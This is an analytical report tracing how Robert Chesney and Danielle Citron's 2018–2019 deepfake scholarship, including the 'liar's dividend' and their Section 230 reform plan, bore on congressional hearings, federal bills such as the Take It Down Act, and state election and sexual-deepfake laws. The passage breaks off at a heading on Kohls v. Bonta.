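# The Influence of Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's Deepfake Scholarship on US Legislation and Policy

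## What Chesney and Citron argued and what they proposed

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. The name comes from pornography. A Reddit user released a tool for putting celebrities' faces into sex videos, and a forum for the results drew more than 100,000 users before it closed. In 2018 two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, circulated a long article on what else the technology might do and how the law could respond. Federal and state legislators soon took up the subject. Whether the article influenced them is documented in some cases, but in others it can only be guessed.

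Chesney, of the University of Texas, works on national security and cybersecurity law and co-founded Lawfare, an online publication about national security law. Citron writes on privacy and online abuse and is vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an advocacy group. She taught at the University of Maryland in 2018 and later moved to Boston University and then the University of Virginia.

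Chesney and Citron published their argument in stages, starting with a sketch in a short Lawfare post, *Deepfakes* (2018), on 21 February 2018. They finished the full article that July and posted it a week later as *Deep Fakes* (2018) on SSRN, a public repository for academic papers. *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, a shorter essay for general readers, ran in the January/February 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. The final version, *Deep Fakes* (2019), appeared in the *California Law Review*, and the University of Texas dates it 15 October 2019. By then the full text had been public for fifteen months. The first state laws on deepfakes and the June 2019 House hearing at which Citron testified came during those months, so any early lawmakers who drew on the article used the draft. They would have missed little, because an early copy of the draft already contains the liar's dividend,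 the constitutional argument and the plan for changing platform liability.

### The harms

Chesney and Citron use "deep fake" (their spelling) for any hyper-realistic digital falsification, but their opening example barely fits even this broad definition. In March 2018, someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Chesney and Citron call the forgery poor and do not link it to machine learning. It looks more like a cheapfake, which is misleading media made by ordinary editing. Many people believed it even though the original was easy to find and journalists quickly debunked the altered version.

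Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to become more convincing and easier to make. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces imitations of real material while a second tries to detect them, and each round of feedback improves the next imitation. The method needs data and know-how rather than scarce physical inputs, so they expected it to spread to almost anyone. They also expected social media to circulate the fakes, because people pass on what others seem to believe, favour negative and surprising news, and mostly see material that suits their existing views.

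Chesney and Citron separate harms to individuals and organisations from harms to society. The first group consists of exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation includes blackmail, fake kidnapping claims and sexual deepfakes, which show a real person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. They predicted that most victims of sexual deepfakes would be women. One user of the chat service Discord described making a "pretty good" video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photographs taken from her social media accounts. Sabotage means damaging a reputation at a critical moment. Their example is a genuine video of the football player Laremy Tunsil smoking marijuana, which someone released just before the 2016 professional draft and which may have cost him as much as $16 million. A fake could do the same damage, and a correction the next day would not restore his place in the draft.

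Chesney and Citron list the harms to society at large as distorted policy debate, manipulated elections, lost trust in institutions, deeper social divisions, public panic, diplomatic incidents, harm to military and intelligence work, and a more timid press. As with the draft, timing matters in elections, because voters cannot take back their votes after a fake is debunked. There is less evidence for these public harms than for the private ones. Sexual deepfakes already had identifiable victims, whereas the case for public harms rests on imagined examples and older kinds of deceit, such as Russia's release of stolen and partly altered documents before the 2017 French election. They acknowledge that this operation failed and call it a bullet dodged.

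### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron set the liar's dividend apart from the other harms, which all come from fakes that people believe. The liar's dividend is the benefit a liar gains when public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The liar can benefit without anyone making a deepfake.

Suppose a contractor secretly films a city official pocketing an envelope of cash, and the film is genuine. In a town where nobody has heard of deepfakes, the official has only weak excuses, such as that the money was a repaid loan or that the clip leaves out what came before. He cannot plausibly deny being in the room, because his neighbours treat a video of his face and voice as proof that he was there.

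Suppose the same film appears some years later, after people in the town have learned from news reports and public warnings that software can put anyone's face and voice into a video. This time the official calls it a deepfake. He does not need to prove that, or even to persuade most people. His supporters would rather not believe the film, and now they have a respectable reason not to. Undecided voters cannot check it themselves, so they may wait for an expert, and the vote may take place before an expert has assessed the film.

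Public education strengthens the liar's dividend. Viewers learn that convincing video can be false, but not which videos are false, so they doubt genuine recordings as readily as forged ones. The more people a campaign reaches, the more of them will find the official's denial believable. As Chesney and Citron put it, the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". They never found a way around this, and in *Disinformation on Steroids*, a policy brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, they warned that an awareness campaign would make the problem worse but still recommended telling the public.

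Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend," but the idea developed over several months and was not theirs alone. Their Lawfare post said only that deepfakes might give people a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence. That May, the journalist Franklin Foer predicted in *The Atlantic* that culprits caught on camera would declare the footage a concoction, and Chesney and Citron's final article quotes him. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that if deepfakes had been common in 2016, Donald Trump could much more easily have disputed the tape in which he brags about groping women. These were all predictions, and researchers tested them only later.

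### Why they opposed a general ban

When Chesney and Citron wrote, no American law banned deepfakes outright. They did not want such a ban, because the technology can also give a patient with a paralysing disease a synthetic version of their own voice or let an artist mock a president. They considered a narrower ban that would apply only to creators who intended to deceive and whose deepfakes caused serious harm. They had misgivings about this too, because intent is often unclear and officials would be quicker to find it in speakers whose politics they disliked.

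The constitutional obstacle was *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that punished people for falsely claiming military honours. A majority of the justices held that speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. They agreed that government may regulate harmful falsehoods but disagreed about when. The plurality would allow punishment where the speaker intends a "legally cognizable harm" of a kind the law has traditionally recognised. The concurring justices would ask whether a rule does disproportionate damage to free speech. The dissenters would not have protected harmful falsehoods that serve no legitimate purpose.

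As Chesney and Citron read *Alvarez*, the justices agreed that rules on false statements about politics, history and other public matters must pass strict scrutiny. This is the most demanding constitutional test, and it requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Chesney and Citron thought a flat ban on deepfakes was unlikely to survive a challenge. But *Alvarez* leaves considerable room for narrow rules, because fraud, defamation of private persons, true threats, blackmail and incitement to imminent violence have never had full constitutional protection. Using a deepfake for one of these purposes does not give it any more protection.

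Chesney and Citron doubted that laws against election lies would survive in court. Several states had tried them, and federal appeals courts had struck down Minnesota's in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016. They wrote that deepfakes "may not change that result". They saw better prospects for a ban on impersonating officials or candidates, though they said only that it "may" survive. They relied on the law professor Helen Norton, who argues that statutes against impersonating officials raise little First Amendment difficulty, since a lie about who is speaking deprives listeners of a means of judging what they hear. This matters for drafting because legislators can defend a ban on counterfeiting a candidate's voice as a rule about the source of speech, unlike a law that punishes false claims about the candidate for their content.

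### What they proposed

Their most developed proposal concerns Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. Congress passed it after a court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory comments because Prodigy had tried to filter its message boards and had done so imperfectly. Section 230 therefore protects platforms that remove offensive material in good faith. It also forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of a user's words, and judges have read this rule very broadly. In one case, a man sued the dating app Grindr because another user was impersonating him and had sent more than 1,000 strangers to his home. Grindr had not acted on his many complaints, but the courts dismissed the suit under Section 230.

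Chesney and Citron wanted a platform to keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps against illegal uses of its service. The idea came from a 2017 article by Citron and Benjamin Wittes, and the early draft reproduces their proposed amendment, which adds to the statute's existing sentence a requirement that the provider "takes reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its services". If a victim sued, the platform would have to show what it does about unlawful content in general. If its efforts were reasonable, the suit would end. If not, the court could treat the platform as a publisher, and the victim would still have to prove defamation or another recognised wrong.

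What counts as reasonable would depend on the size of the service and the tools available. As long as nobody could reliably detect deepfakes, a platform would have had little duty to find them, so the reform was likely to help future victims more than those in 2018.

Four safeguards were meant to keep nervous platforms from deleting lawful speech:

- The amendment would expire unless Congress renewed it, and in the meantime someone would collect data on what platforms removed and how far they relied on automatic filters.
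- Caps would limit the damages a court could award.
- A federal rule would deter frivolous suits designed to silence protected speech.
- A victim would have to notify the platform, and allow it a fixed time to respond, before suing.

In the law review, Chesney and Citron say that Congress should amend Section 230. In *Foreign Affairs*, they say only that Congress could, and add that it is "far from obvious" that the gain would justify the harm to free expression. They also worried there that large platforms could afford the new duties but small competitors could not. A legislator who had read only the *Foreign Affairs* essay might reasonably have thought Chesney and Citron were undecided.

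They expected less from criminal law. Federal cyberstalking law, with penalties of up to five years in prison, already covers some deepfakes, as do several states' laws on online impersonation. But local police often lack the training to pursue online abuse, and foreign intelligence officers have little to fear from an American indictment. The article does not draft a new criminal offence, even for sexual deepfakes. Citron had argued for criminal penalties in a related field in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, a 2014 article with Mary Anne Franks, so her work could have influenced a later statute on sexual deepfakes even if this article did not. In *Foreign Affairs*, Chesney and Citron came closer to defining an offence, suggesting that a law could in theory punish someone who makes a deepfake of a real person intending to deceive and expecting a specific kind of harm.

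Chesney and Citron discussed disclosure only briefly. They thought there "might be room" for a rule requiring creators of campaign material to reveal that a video or recording is fake, since the Supreme Court has upheld rules that make campaign speakers identify themselves. But they noted that the large online platforms had long resisted the Federal Election Commission's disclosure rules, and that a damaging fake would probably circulate as a raw clip rather than as an advertisement.

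Chesney and Citron preferred sanctions as a response to foreign governments. The president can impose these quickly, but only after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Obama had declared one over malicious hacking in 2015 and later extended it to election interference. In March 2018 the Trump administration used it against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread false information in American politics. The Treasury also cited stolen personal data, which left it unclear whether spreading false information would have been enough to justify the sanctions. Chesney and Citron therefore recommended a new emergency order that would cover foreign attempts to inject false information into American political debate, without requiring proof of hacking.

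Chesney and Citron doubted that software would reliably catch fakes, which made the problem urgent. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, had said that a conclusive test was decades away, and forgers could train their programs against each new detector. Digital signatures that certify a recording at the moment of capture would help only if device makers and platforms all adopted them. In their brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, they still called for more federal research on detection and certification.

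They also feared a remedy that the market might supply on its own. Politicians and celebrities could pay a company to record their movements, surroundings and conversations, to have an alibi against any fake. Employers might then require the same of their staff. People who refused would seem to have something to hide, and would still appear in other people's recordings. Chesney and Citron said the likely harm to society was profound. They claimed this part of the article as new more clearly than any other.

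### What counts as influence

Much of this was available elsewhere. Journalists were already warning about political deepfakes, and any legislative lawyer could read *Alvarez*. Drafters may have exempted parody and required intent to harm solely because of the Supreme Court's decision. A bill that resembles the article, or that came soon after it, was therefore plausibly influenced by it, but neither fact establishes influence.

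The best documentary evidence of influence is a lawmaker's own statement that Chesney and Citron's work prompted or shaped a measure, or a record that either of them drafted text or advised the people who did. A citation in an official document, such as a committee report, also counts, though it proves only that someone read the work and thought it worth naming. Use of the phrase "liar's dividend" is helpful evidence too, because a legislator who uses it has encountered their work directly or indirectly, while one who only worries about fake videos may not have. The Minnesota House of Representatives has a copy of the Lawfare post on its website, so someone evidently thought legislators should see it, but the copy alone doesn't prove that any of them changed a bill because of it.

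## How Congress took up their work

The best evidence that members of Congress knew Chesney and Citron's work comes from a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019. Citron was one of four witnesses, and one member told her he had read the article. The deepfake provisions that Congress enacted six months later are harder to connect to their work. They required an intelligence report and a prize for detection software, neither of which Citron had asked the committee for.

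### Before the hearing

Citron had worked with congressional offices for years. According to the biography attached to her *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), she had helped the offices of Representative Katharine Clark and Senators Elizabeth Warren, Kamala Harris and Dianne Feinstein with federal legislation. She had also spoken at congressional briefings on cyberstalking in 2015 and on online harassment in 2017, before anyone used the word "deepfake". She does not say whether any of the four offices consulted her about deepfakes.

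Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, said at the hearing that he and Chesney had met a few months earlier to talk about "some of these issues". In their article, Chesney and Citron also thank an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. Washington policy people therefore heard their argument early, but the acknowledgment does not show whether any legislators were in the audience.

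Late in 2018, a few months after the draft appeared, Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act. As beSpacific describes it, the bill would have made it illegal to create a deepfake for distribution, or to knowingly distribute one, if it would facilitate a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation). The bill was close to the narrow kind of ban that Chesney and Citron had considered with misgivings, since it covered only deepfakes that would facilitate something already unlawful.

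In a footnote to her written testimony, Citron wrote that it "may be possible" to draft a federal criminal ban narrow enough to survive in court, and described Sasse's bill, which would also have applied to platforms that knowingly published such material. She did not endorse the bill or claim any part in it. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. Its resemblance to the article makes influence plausible, but a drafter who had read only *Alvarez* could have chosen the same design.

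### The hearing of 13 June 2019

A few weeks before the hearing, millions of people had watched a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, pointed out that this was a cheapfake. He said his concern began in 2016, when he feared that Russia would mix forged documents with the real ones it had stolen.

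He then told the committee that real information can also pass for fake, which he described as "the so-called 'liar's dividend'". He did not credit the phrase to anyone at that point, according to the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat, later asked Citron what to do about politicians who dismiss real recordings of their crimes. Citron remarked that Sewell was using "my phrase with Bobby Chesney", and Sewell replied that she knew.

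Castro said he had enjoyed the article and asked Citron what value a fake has. A court would face the same question in deciding how far to protect one. Citron replied that the value could be profound, in art for example, and that the law should therefore consider the fake's context and the harm it does.

Near the end, Schiff joked that politicians name the source of an expression the first time they use it, say that somebody once said it the second time, and by the third time it is "pretty much yours". "So liar's dividend is now out ..." he added. Such borrowing makes influence harder to measure, because a legislator who picked up the idea at third hand would probably leave no trace of where it came from.

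Citron told Sewell that public education must cover the liar's dividend as well as deepfakes, so that people become "skeptical without being nihilistic". She also said that the dividend had already appeared "in practice" when President Trump disputed the *Access Hollywood* tape and his own televised interview with Lester Holt. In her written statement, she claimed only that Trump had tried this and that more people might have believed him if they had known more about deepfakes.

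Citron spent much of her opening statement on Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who reports on corruption and the persecution of religious minorities. Soon after Ayyub published a provocative article in April 2018, a deepfake sex video of her spread to phones across India, along with her home address and the suggestion that she was available for sex. She stayed offline for several months. Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, asked whether this would have been a crime in the United States. Citron said that it might count as cyberstalking, but that cyberstalking requires repeated acts by the same person. In a case like Ayyub's, one person posts the video, another the address and a third the invitation, so the person who started it would probably escape prosecution.

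### The argument over platforms

Schiff asked whether it was time to end platforms' immunity under Section 230. Citron wanted to keep it only for platforms with reasonable moderation practices, as she and Wittes had proposed, and she offered the committee their sample statute.

Devin Nunes of California, the senior Republican, objected that the companies' filters already caught conservatives far more often than Democrats, and that any new duty would depend on what "reasonable" meant. Citron answered the second objection from negligence law, under which people who cause harm are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. She said that judges and juries apply that standard all the time, and that ten years of commercial moderation had given them industry practice to compare with. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can define the word, but it is less useful to a company that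 wants to know its duties in advance, because courts settle the meaning of reasonable care one lawsuit at a time.

Her plan got little support on the panel. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked the other witnesses whether the law should treat platforms as publishers again. Citron interrupted to say that she did not want this, since publishers can be liable for defamation however careful they are. David Doermann, who had run a program on detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought it was too late to restore that kind of editorial control. Jack Clark, the policy director of the AI company OpenAI, agreed and warned that users would set up new platforms to evade the rules.

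Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, objected to Citron's view that platforms should have taken the Pelosi video down and should, by default, remove impersonations once they identify them. He called this "one of the more scary things I have heard this morning". He distinguished a video posted by Russia from the same video published by *Mad* magazine, and he feared for the tradition of mocking politicians, "who richly deserve being satirized". He left Citron no time to reply.

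Citron and Himes disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Citron had already told Nunes that she would leave satire and parody alone, and she later said that Facebook was right to keep up a fake video of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, because it was satire. She was also describing what companies should choose to do, and the First Amendment does not stop a private company from removing a video. But Himes had found a real difficulty, because Citron's default requires a moderator to decide whether a mocking video is a joke or a deception, and the Pelosi video could be either, depending on who posted it and who was watching. Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, preferred that platforms label and check videos that were spreading fast.

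### The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act

Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced that summer's most ambitious deepfake bill on 12 June 2019, the day before the hearing, so nothing Citron said there could have shaped it. Clarke said in a statement that she wanted to prevent election interference by foreign and domestic actors (quoted in Frost, 2019, *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos*).

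The bill, H.R. 3230, centered on a requirement to label deepfakes. Lipkowitz (2020), in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, examined the 2019 text, and the section numbers he cites match those in the version Clarke introduced in 2021 (U.S. House of Representatives, *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act*, 2021). The 2021 text applies the requirement to anyone who produces a deepfake intending or knowing that it will go on the internet. A video must carry a digital watermark. If it has sound, it must also include a spoken statement that it has been altered and a written one along the bottom of the picture throughout. A sound recording must open with a spoken notice and repeat it during every further two minutes.

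Breaking these rules becomes a crime, with up to five years in prison, only if the person does so knowingly and in one of four situations:

- The deepfake is sexual, and the person intends to humiliate or harass its subject.
- The person intends to cause violence, provoke an armed or diplomatic conflict, or interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the deepfake poses a credible threat of doing so.
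- The person is committing fraud, identity theft or a related crime.
- The person is acting for a foreign power that wants to influence an election or a debate over domestic policy.

The same penalties apply to someone who strips the labels from another person's deepfake in one of these situations.

Anyone who failed to label a deepfake could owe the government a civil penalty of up to $150,000, whether or not they meant any harm. The people shown could also sue for their actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever was greater. The fixed sum rose from $50,000 for ordinary harm, or a tangible risk of it, to $150,000 for a sexual deepfake meant to humiliate or harass. Victims could ask the court to seal the case so that suing did not draw more attention to the video.

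Creators need not add the spoken and written notices where no reasonable person would mistake the fake for real, as with parody, historical re-enactment and fiction. Government employees working for public safety or national security are also exempt from the notices. Neither exemption covers the watermark, so a comedian's deepfake of a president would still need one unless the attorney general exempted that whole class of videos by regulation. The attorney general could also waive any of the requirements for creators who showed that compliance would impede lawful speech.

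The bill's criminal clauses apply to fraud, violence and other specific harms, much as Chesney and Citron's reading of *Alvarez* recommends. The general duty to label is much broader than anything in their article, where they thought only that there might be room for a disclosure rule in campaigns. The waiver also raises their concern about political bias, because it would let a political appointee decide which speakers to excuse. The bill put its main burden on creators, whereas Chesney and Citron had worked hardest on a plan for platforms.

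Asked the next day who should label deepfakes, Citron testified that the creator should, as in campaign finance law. The bill takes the same approach, but when Heck asked how the United States could enforce such a rule against a foreigner, she conceded that it could not. In the Washington Examiner's *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts* (2019), Armand Cucciniello, a former Defense Department strategist, compared the labelling rule to requiring burglars to warn the homeowner. Lipkowitz agreed that the bill was unlikely to stop malicious deepfakes, but he valued it for giving honest creators clear rules and victims a claim in the rare cases where someone identifies the culprit.

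The one adviser to Yvette Clarke's office on record is Mutale Nkonde, a journalist and AI policy adviser. A witness biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) says that Nkonde worked with the office as it introduced the deepfake bill. Nkonde had earlier helped it draft a bill on biased algorithms. Citron's list of congressional offices does not include Clarke's, though it does include that of the similarly named Katherine Clark of Massachusetts. The case that Chesney and Citron influenced this bill therefore rests on timing and subject.

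The bill died in committee. LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) lists 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after 28 June 2019, when the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee received it. Two of the sponsors, André Carson and Raja Krishnamoorthi, sat on the Intelligence Committee. Clarke reintroduced the bill in April 2021 with 23 co-sponsors, but it also failed.

In September 2023 Clarke introduced a third version of the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act with one co-sponsor, Glenn Ivey of Maryland. It added requirements that social media platforms detect deepfakes and support content credentials (data attached to a file that record where it came from). Clarke's office said in announcing it that the original bill was meant to help victims of deepfake pornography seek justice (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2023). This only partly matches the record from 2019, when Clarke had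 spoken of elections and the bill's official title mentioned only disinformation. The 2023 version also died, and AGORA lists it as defunct (*DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, Sec. 2 ("Transparency Requirements")*, 2023).

### What Congress enacted

Congress passed its first deepfake law as a small part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2020, which President Trump signed on 20 December 2019. The NDAA is the yearly defense policy law, and it often includes loosely related provisions. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) identifies two sections of the act on deepfakes.

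Section 5709 required the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to report to the intelligence committees within 180 days on how foreign governments use or might use deepfakes. Under the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, the director must assess China's and Russia's deepfake capabilities, name the government bodies there that support the work, and say how quickly and confidently American agencies can recognise a fake.

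The section also requires the director to notify the committees whenever there is credible information that a foreign entity has targeted American elections or politics with a deepfake, or is about to. This applies only if the director can also attribute the campaign to a foreign government or person. Schiff had warned at the hearing that attribution would be "a constant challenge", so the cases that are hardest to attribute may never trigger a notice. The section does not require anyone to tell the public or the candidate.

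Section 5724 created a competition for technology that detects deepfakes automatically, with up to $5 million in prizes. It goes back to H.R. 3494, the House intelligence bill that Schiff introduced on 26 June 2019, thirteen days after the hearing. According to Bill Sponsor's *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019), the deepfake prize directly followed a prize for 5G wireless technology with the same sum, the same agency in charge and almost the same wording. None of the witnesses had suggested a prize in their oral testimony. Schiff's staff may have had the hearing in mind when they chose deepfakes, but the form of the provision appears to come from a template.

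The bill did not include the intelligence report when Schiff introduced it. The closest match at the hearing is Watts's recommendation that the government maintain intelligence on adversaries able to use deepfakes and on their proxies. He called this the most pressing item on his list and singled out Russia and China. The report also covers the technology's progress, which Clark had asked the government to measure, and detection, which Doermann had said still had far to go. But the hearing may not be the source, because the section refers to an "updated" assessment and "updated" recommendations, which suggests that its drafters were building on an earlier request.

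Citron had devoted part of her written statement to national security, and her brief with Chesney for the Council on Foreign Relations had called for more federal research on detection. Their work may have helped persuade Schiff that the subject deserved attention. But the two sections adopt none of their legal programme. They do not amend Section 230, create an offence or give victims a right to sue.

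The report was due in June 2020. It is unclear whether the director delivered it or whether the prize competition took place. Congress had also required yearly updates. It repealed that requirement in December 2022 but kept the duty to notify the committees about election deepfakes.

The next defense act covered more than foreign governments. Its deepfake reporting requirement grew out of the Deepfakes Report Act, which a bipartisan group introduced on 28 June 2019, fifteen days after the hearing. *Bipartisan Group Introduces Bill to Address Digital Forgery; Rep. Will Hurd Quoted* (Martin, 2019) names Will Hurd, a Texas Republican on the Intelligence Committee, among the bill's House sponsors. In October 2019 the Senate passed a version that required yearly reports from the Department of Homeland Security, including on fraud, civil rights violations and harm to individuals. The House did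 not take it up, but Congress included a similar requirement for five yearly reports in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which it enacted over Trump's veto.

In *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes*, published in The Hill, WilmerHale lawyer Matthew Ferraro interpreted the act's references to vulnerable groups and civil rights as meaning sexual deepfakes. The act also required the Defense Department to study deepfakes of service members and their families, after a swindler posing as an admiral used deepfakes to take almost $300,000 from a California widow. A separate December 2020 law, the IOGAN Act, required the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media.

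This wider agenda is closer to what Citron had stressed, and Hurd was present when she described Ayyub's case. But his own questions that morning were about detection, authentication and which agency should counter disinformation. None of these federal laws would have given someone in Ayyub's position a remedy, and by the end of 2019 Virginia and California had already gone further.

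## Laws on sexual and election deepfakes, and how courts have treated them

Virginia's law took effect on 1 July 2019, less than three weeks after Citron described Rana Ayyub's case to Congress. It was already a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail, to maliciously share or sell a nude image of another person with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The law extended the offence to images created using a recognisable person's likeness. The intent requirement leaves a gap, because someone who posts a deepfake of an actress for amusement or money may not mean to harass her.

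California's AB 602, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, has no such requirement. It allows the person shown to sue anyone who made and disclosed the material and who knew, or should have known, that she had not consented. People who pass on someone else's deepfake are liable only if they knew she had not consented. A victim who cannot prove her losses can claim statutory damages of up to $30,000, or $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The law exempts material of political or newsworthy value, but labelling the video as fake is not a defence.

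A right to sue helps only victims who can find the deepfake's creator and pay a lawyer. Citron had warned the House committee that most people could not afford to sue, and that lawyers would rarely work for a share of the damages because many creators could not pay any.

The form of these laws is not evidence that Chesney and Citron's article influenced them. Virginia amended its existing statute on "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate images without consent. Citron's documented influence is in that older area of law. She helped Maryland legislator Jon Cardin draft a revenge porn bill that became law in 2014, and she advised Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, from 2014 to 2016.

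Citron also told the House committee that she and Mary Anne Franks were drafting a narrow model statute on deepfakes, and that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative was advising state and federal lawmakers. It is unclear what became of the draft. Another law professor, Delfino (2019), soon published her own proposed statute in *Pornographic Deepfakes*. She cited the catalogue of harms in Chesney and Citron's draft paper and proposed a federal offence with restitution for victims, which Chesney and Citron had not done. Delfino thought that no state had yet made sexual deepfakes a crime, but Virginia had.

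### The Take It Down Act

Congress did not create a federal offence until 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the bill the year before. Cruz often told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her that stayed on Snapchat for months. Her case explains at least as well as any law review article why the Act both created a crime and required platforms to remove such images.

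President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the crime as "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. Because causing harm is enough, the Act covers people who do so while posting for amusement, whom Virginia's law might miss. It also covers cases like Ayyub's, because a single publication is enough. Citron had told Congress that cyberstalking law would probably miss such cases.

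The first conviction under the Take It Down Act did not test whether the new offence is constitutional, because the defendant pleaded guilty. James Strahler, an Ohio man with more than 100 AI models on his phone, entered his plea in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, the Act's term for deepfakes. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and he had harassed his victims by telephone and text message. He received 15 years in prison, as reported in 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The new offence carries at most three years even when the victim is a child, so most of that sentence must reflect the other crimes.

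The government has also used the Act against websites. NCOSE, an advocacy group that lobbied for the law, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that federal agencies seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com for distributing sexual deepfakes.

The removal duty took effect a year after the signing. A platform must give people a way to report an intimate image published without their consent, and must remove it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). It then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into nude ones, that they appeared to be breaking the law. The FTC (2026) put the possible penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. In September it was still inviting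 complaints about platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

The duty resembles the notice requirement in Chesney and Citron's plan for Section 230. But American copyright law has used notice and removal since 1998, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The Act also leaves out much of what they wanted, including an expiry date and liability for careless practices in general. It instead punishes a platform for failing to remove a particular image.

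Citron's organisation, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, of which Franks is president, welcomed the federal crime but opposed the removal duty, which it considered open to abuse and likely to disappoint victims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other free-speech groups made a related objection. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith and does not penalise people who send false requests, so a company with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to remove an image without first checking whether the request is valid. Trump gave these critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

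### Bills that would let victims sue

The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would let them claim damages from people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, and it was then held at the desk in the House, according to the bill history in wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. NCOSE was still asking the public to lobby representatives for it that summer. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after the Senate passed an earlier version in 2024.

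Two House bills come closer to Chesney and Citron's main proposal, because they would make Section 230 protection depend on a duty of care. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored both with Republican colleagues. The Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2024 would have required platforms to take reasonable steps against cyberstalking, sexual deepfakes and similar abuse, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The Deepfake Liability Act followed in December 2025.

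If the scholarship influenced the substance of any federal proposal, it was most likely these bills. Citron had argued for conditional immunity years before either bill, and "intimate privacy" is the central term of her 2022 book *The Fight for Privacy*. A drafter who chose that term for a title had probably come across her work, as has a legislator who says "liar's dividend". The title does not show whether she helped to write the text. Both bills are narrower than the 2018 plan, which would have covered unlawful uses of a platform in general.

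### Election deepfakes

Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes, SB 751, in 2019, and California followed that October with AB 730. By mid-2025, 47 states had some law on deepfakes. Most of these laws covered sexual material. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 states with laws on election deepfakes. The four election laws below differ considerably in design.

| Law | When it applies | State of mind | Parody |
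|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | No express exemption |
| California AB 730 (2019) | 60 days before | Actual malice, and intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters | Exempt |
| Minnesota § 609.771 (2023) | 90 days before, later extended | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | No express exemption |
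| California AB 2839 (2024) | 120 days before, in some cases 60 days after | Knowledge and malice | Exempt only with a label |

Texas added its election deepfake offence to an existing section on campaign material that hides its true source. That section already referred to intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and Minnesota used the same phrase four years later. The wording seems to have passed from one state's law to another's without any influence from law review articles. Chesney and Citron favoured rules about who is speaking over rules about what is said, but Texas had such a rule long before they wrote.

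AB 730 was the most cautiously written of the four. Only the candidate shown could sue, and they had to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. California's later laws were written with much less caution, and those were the ones challenged in court.

### *Kohls v. Bonta*

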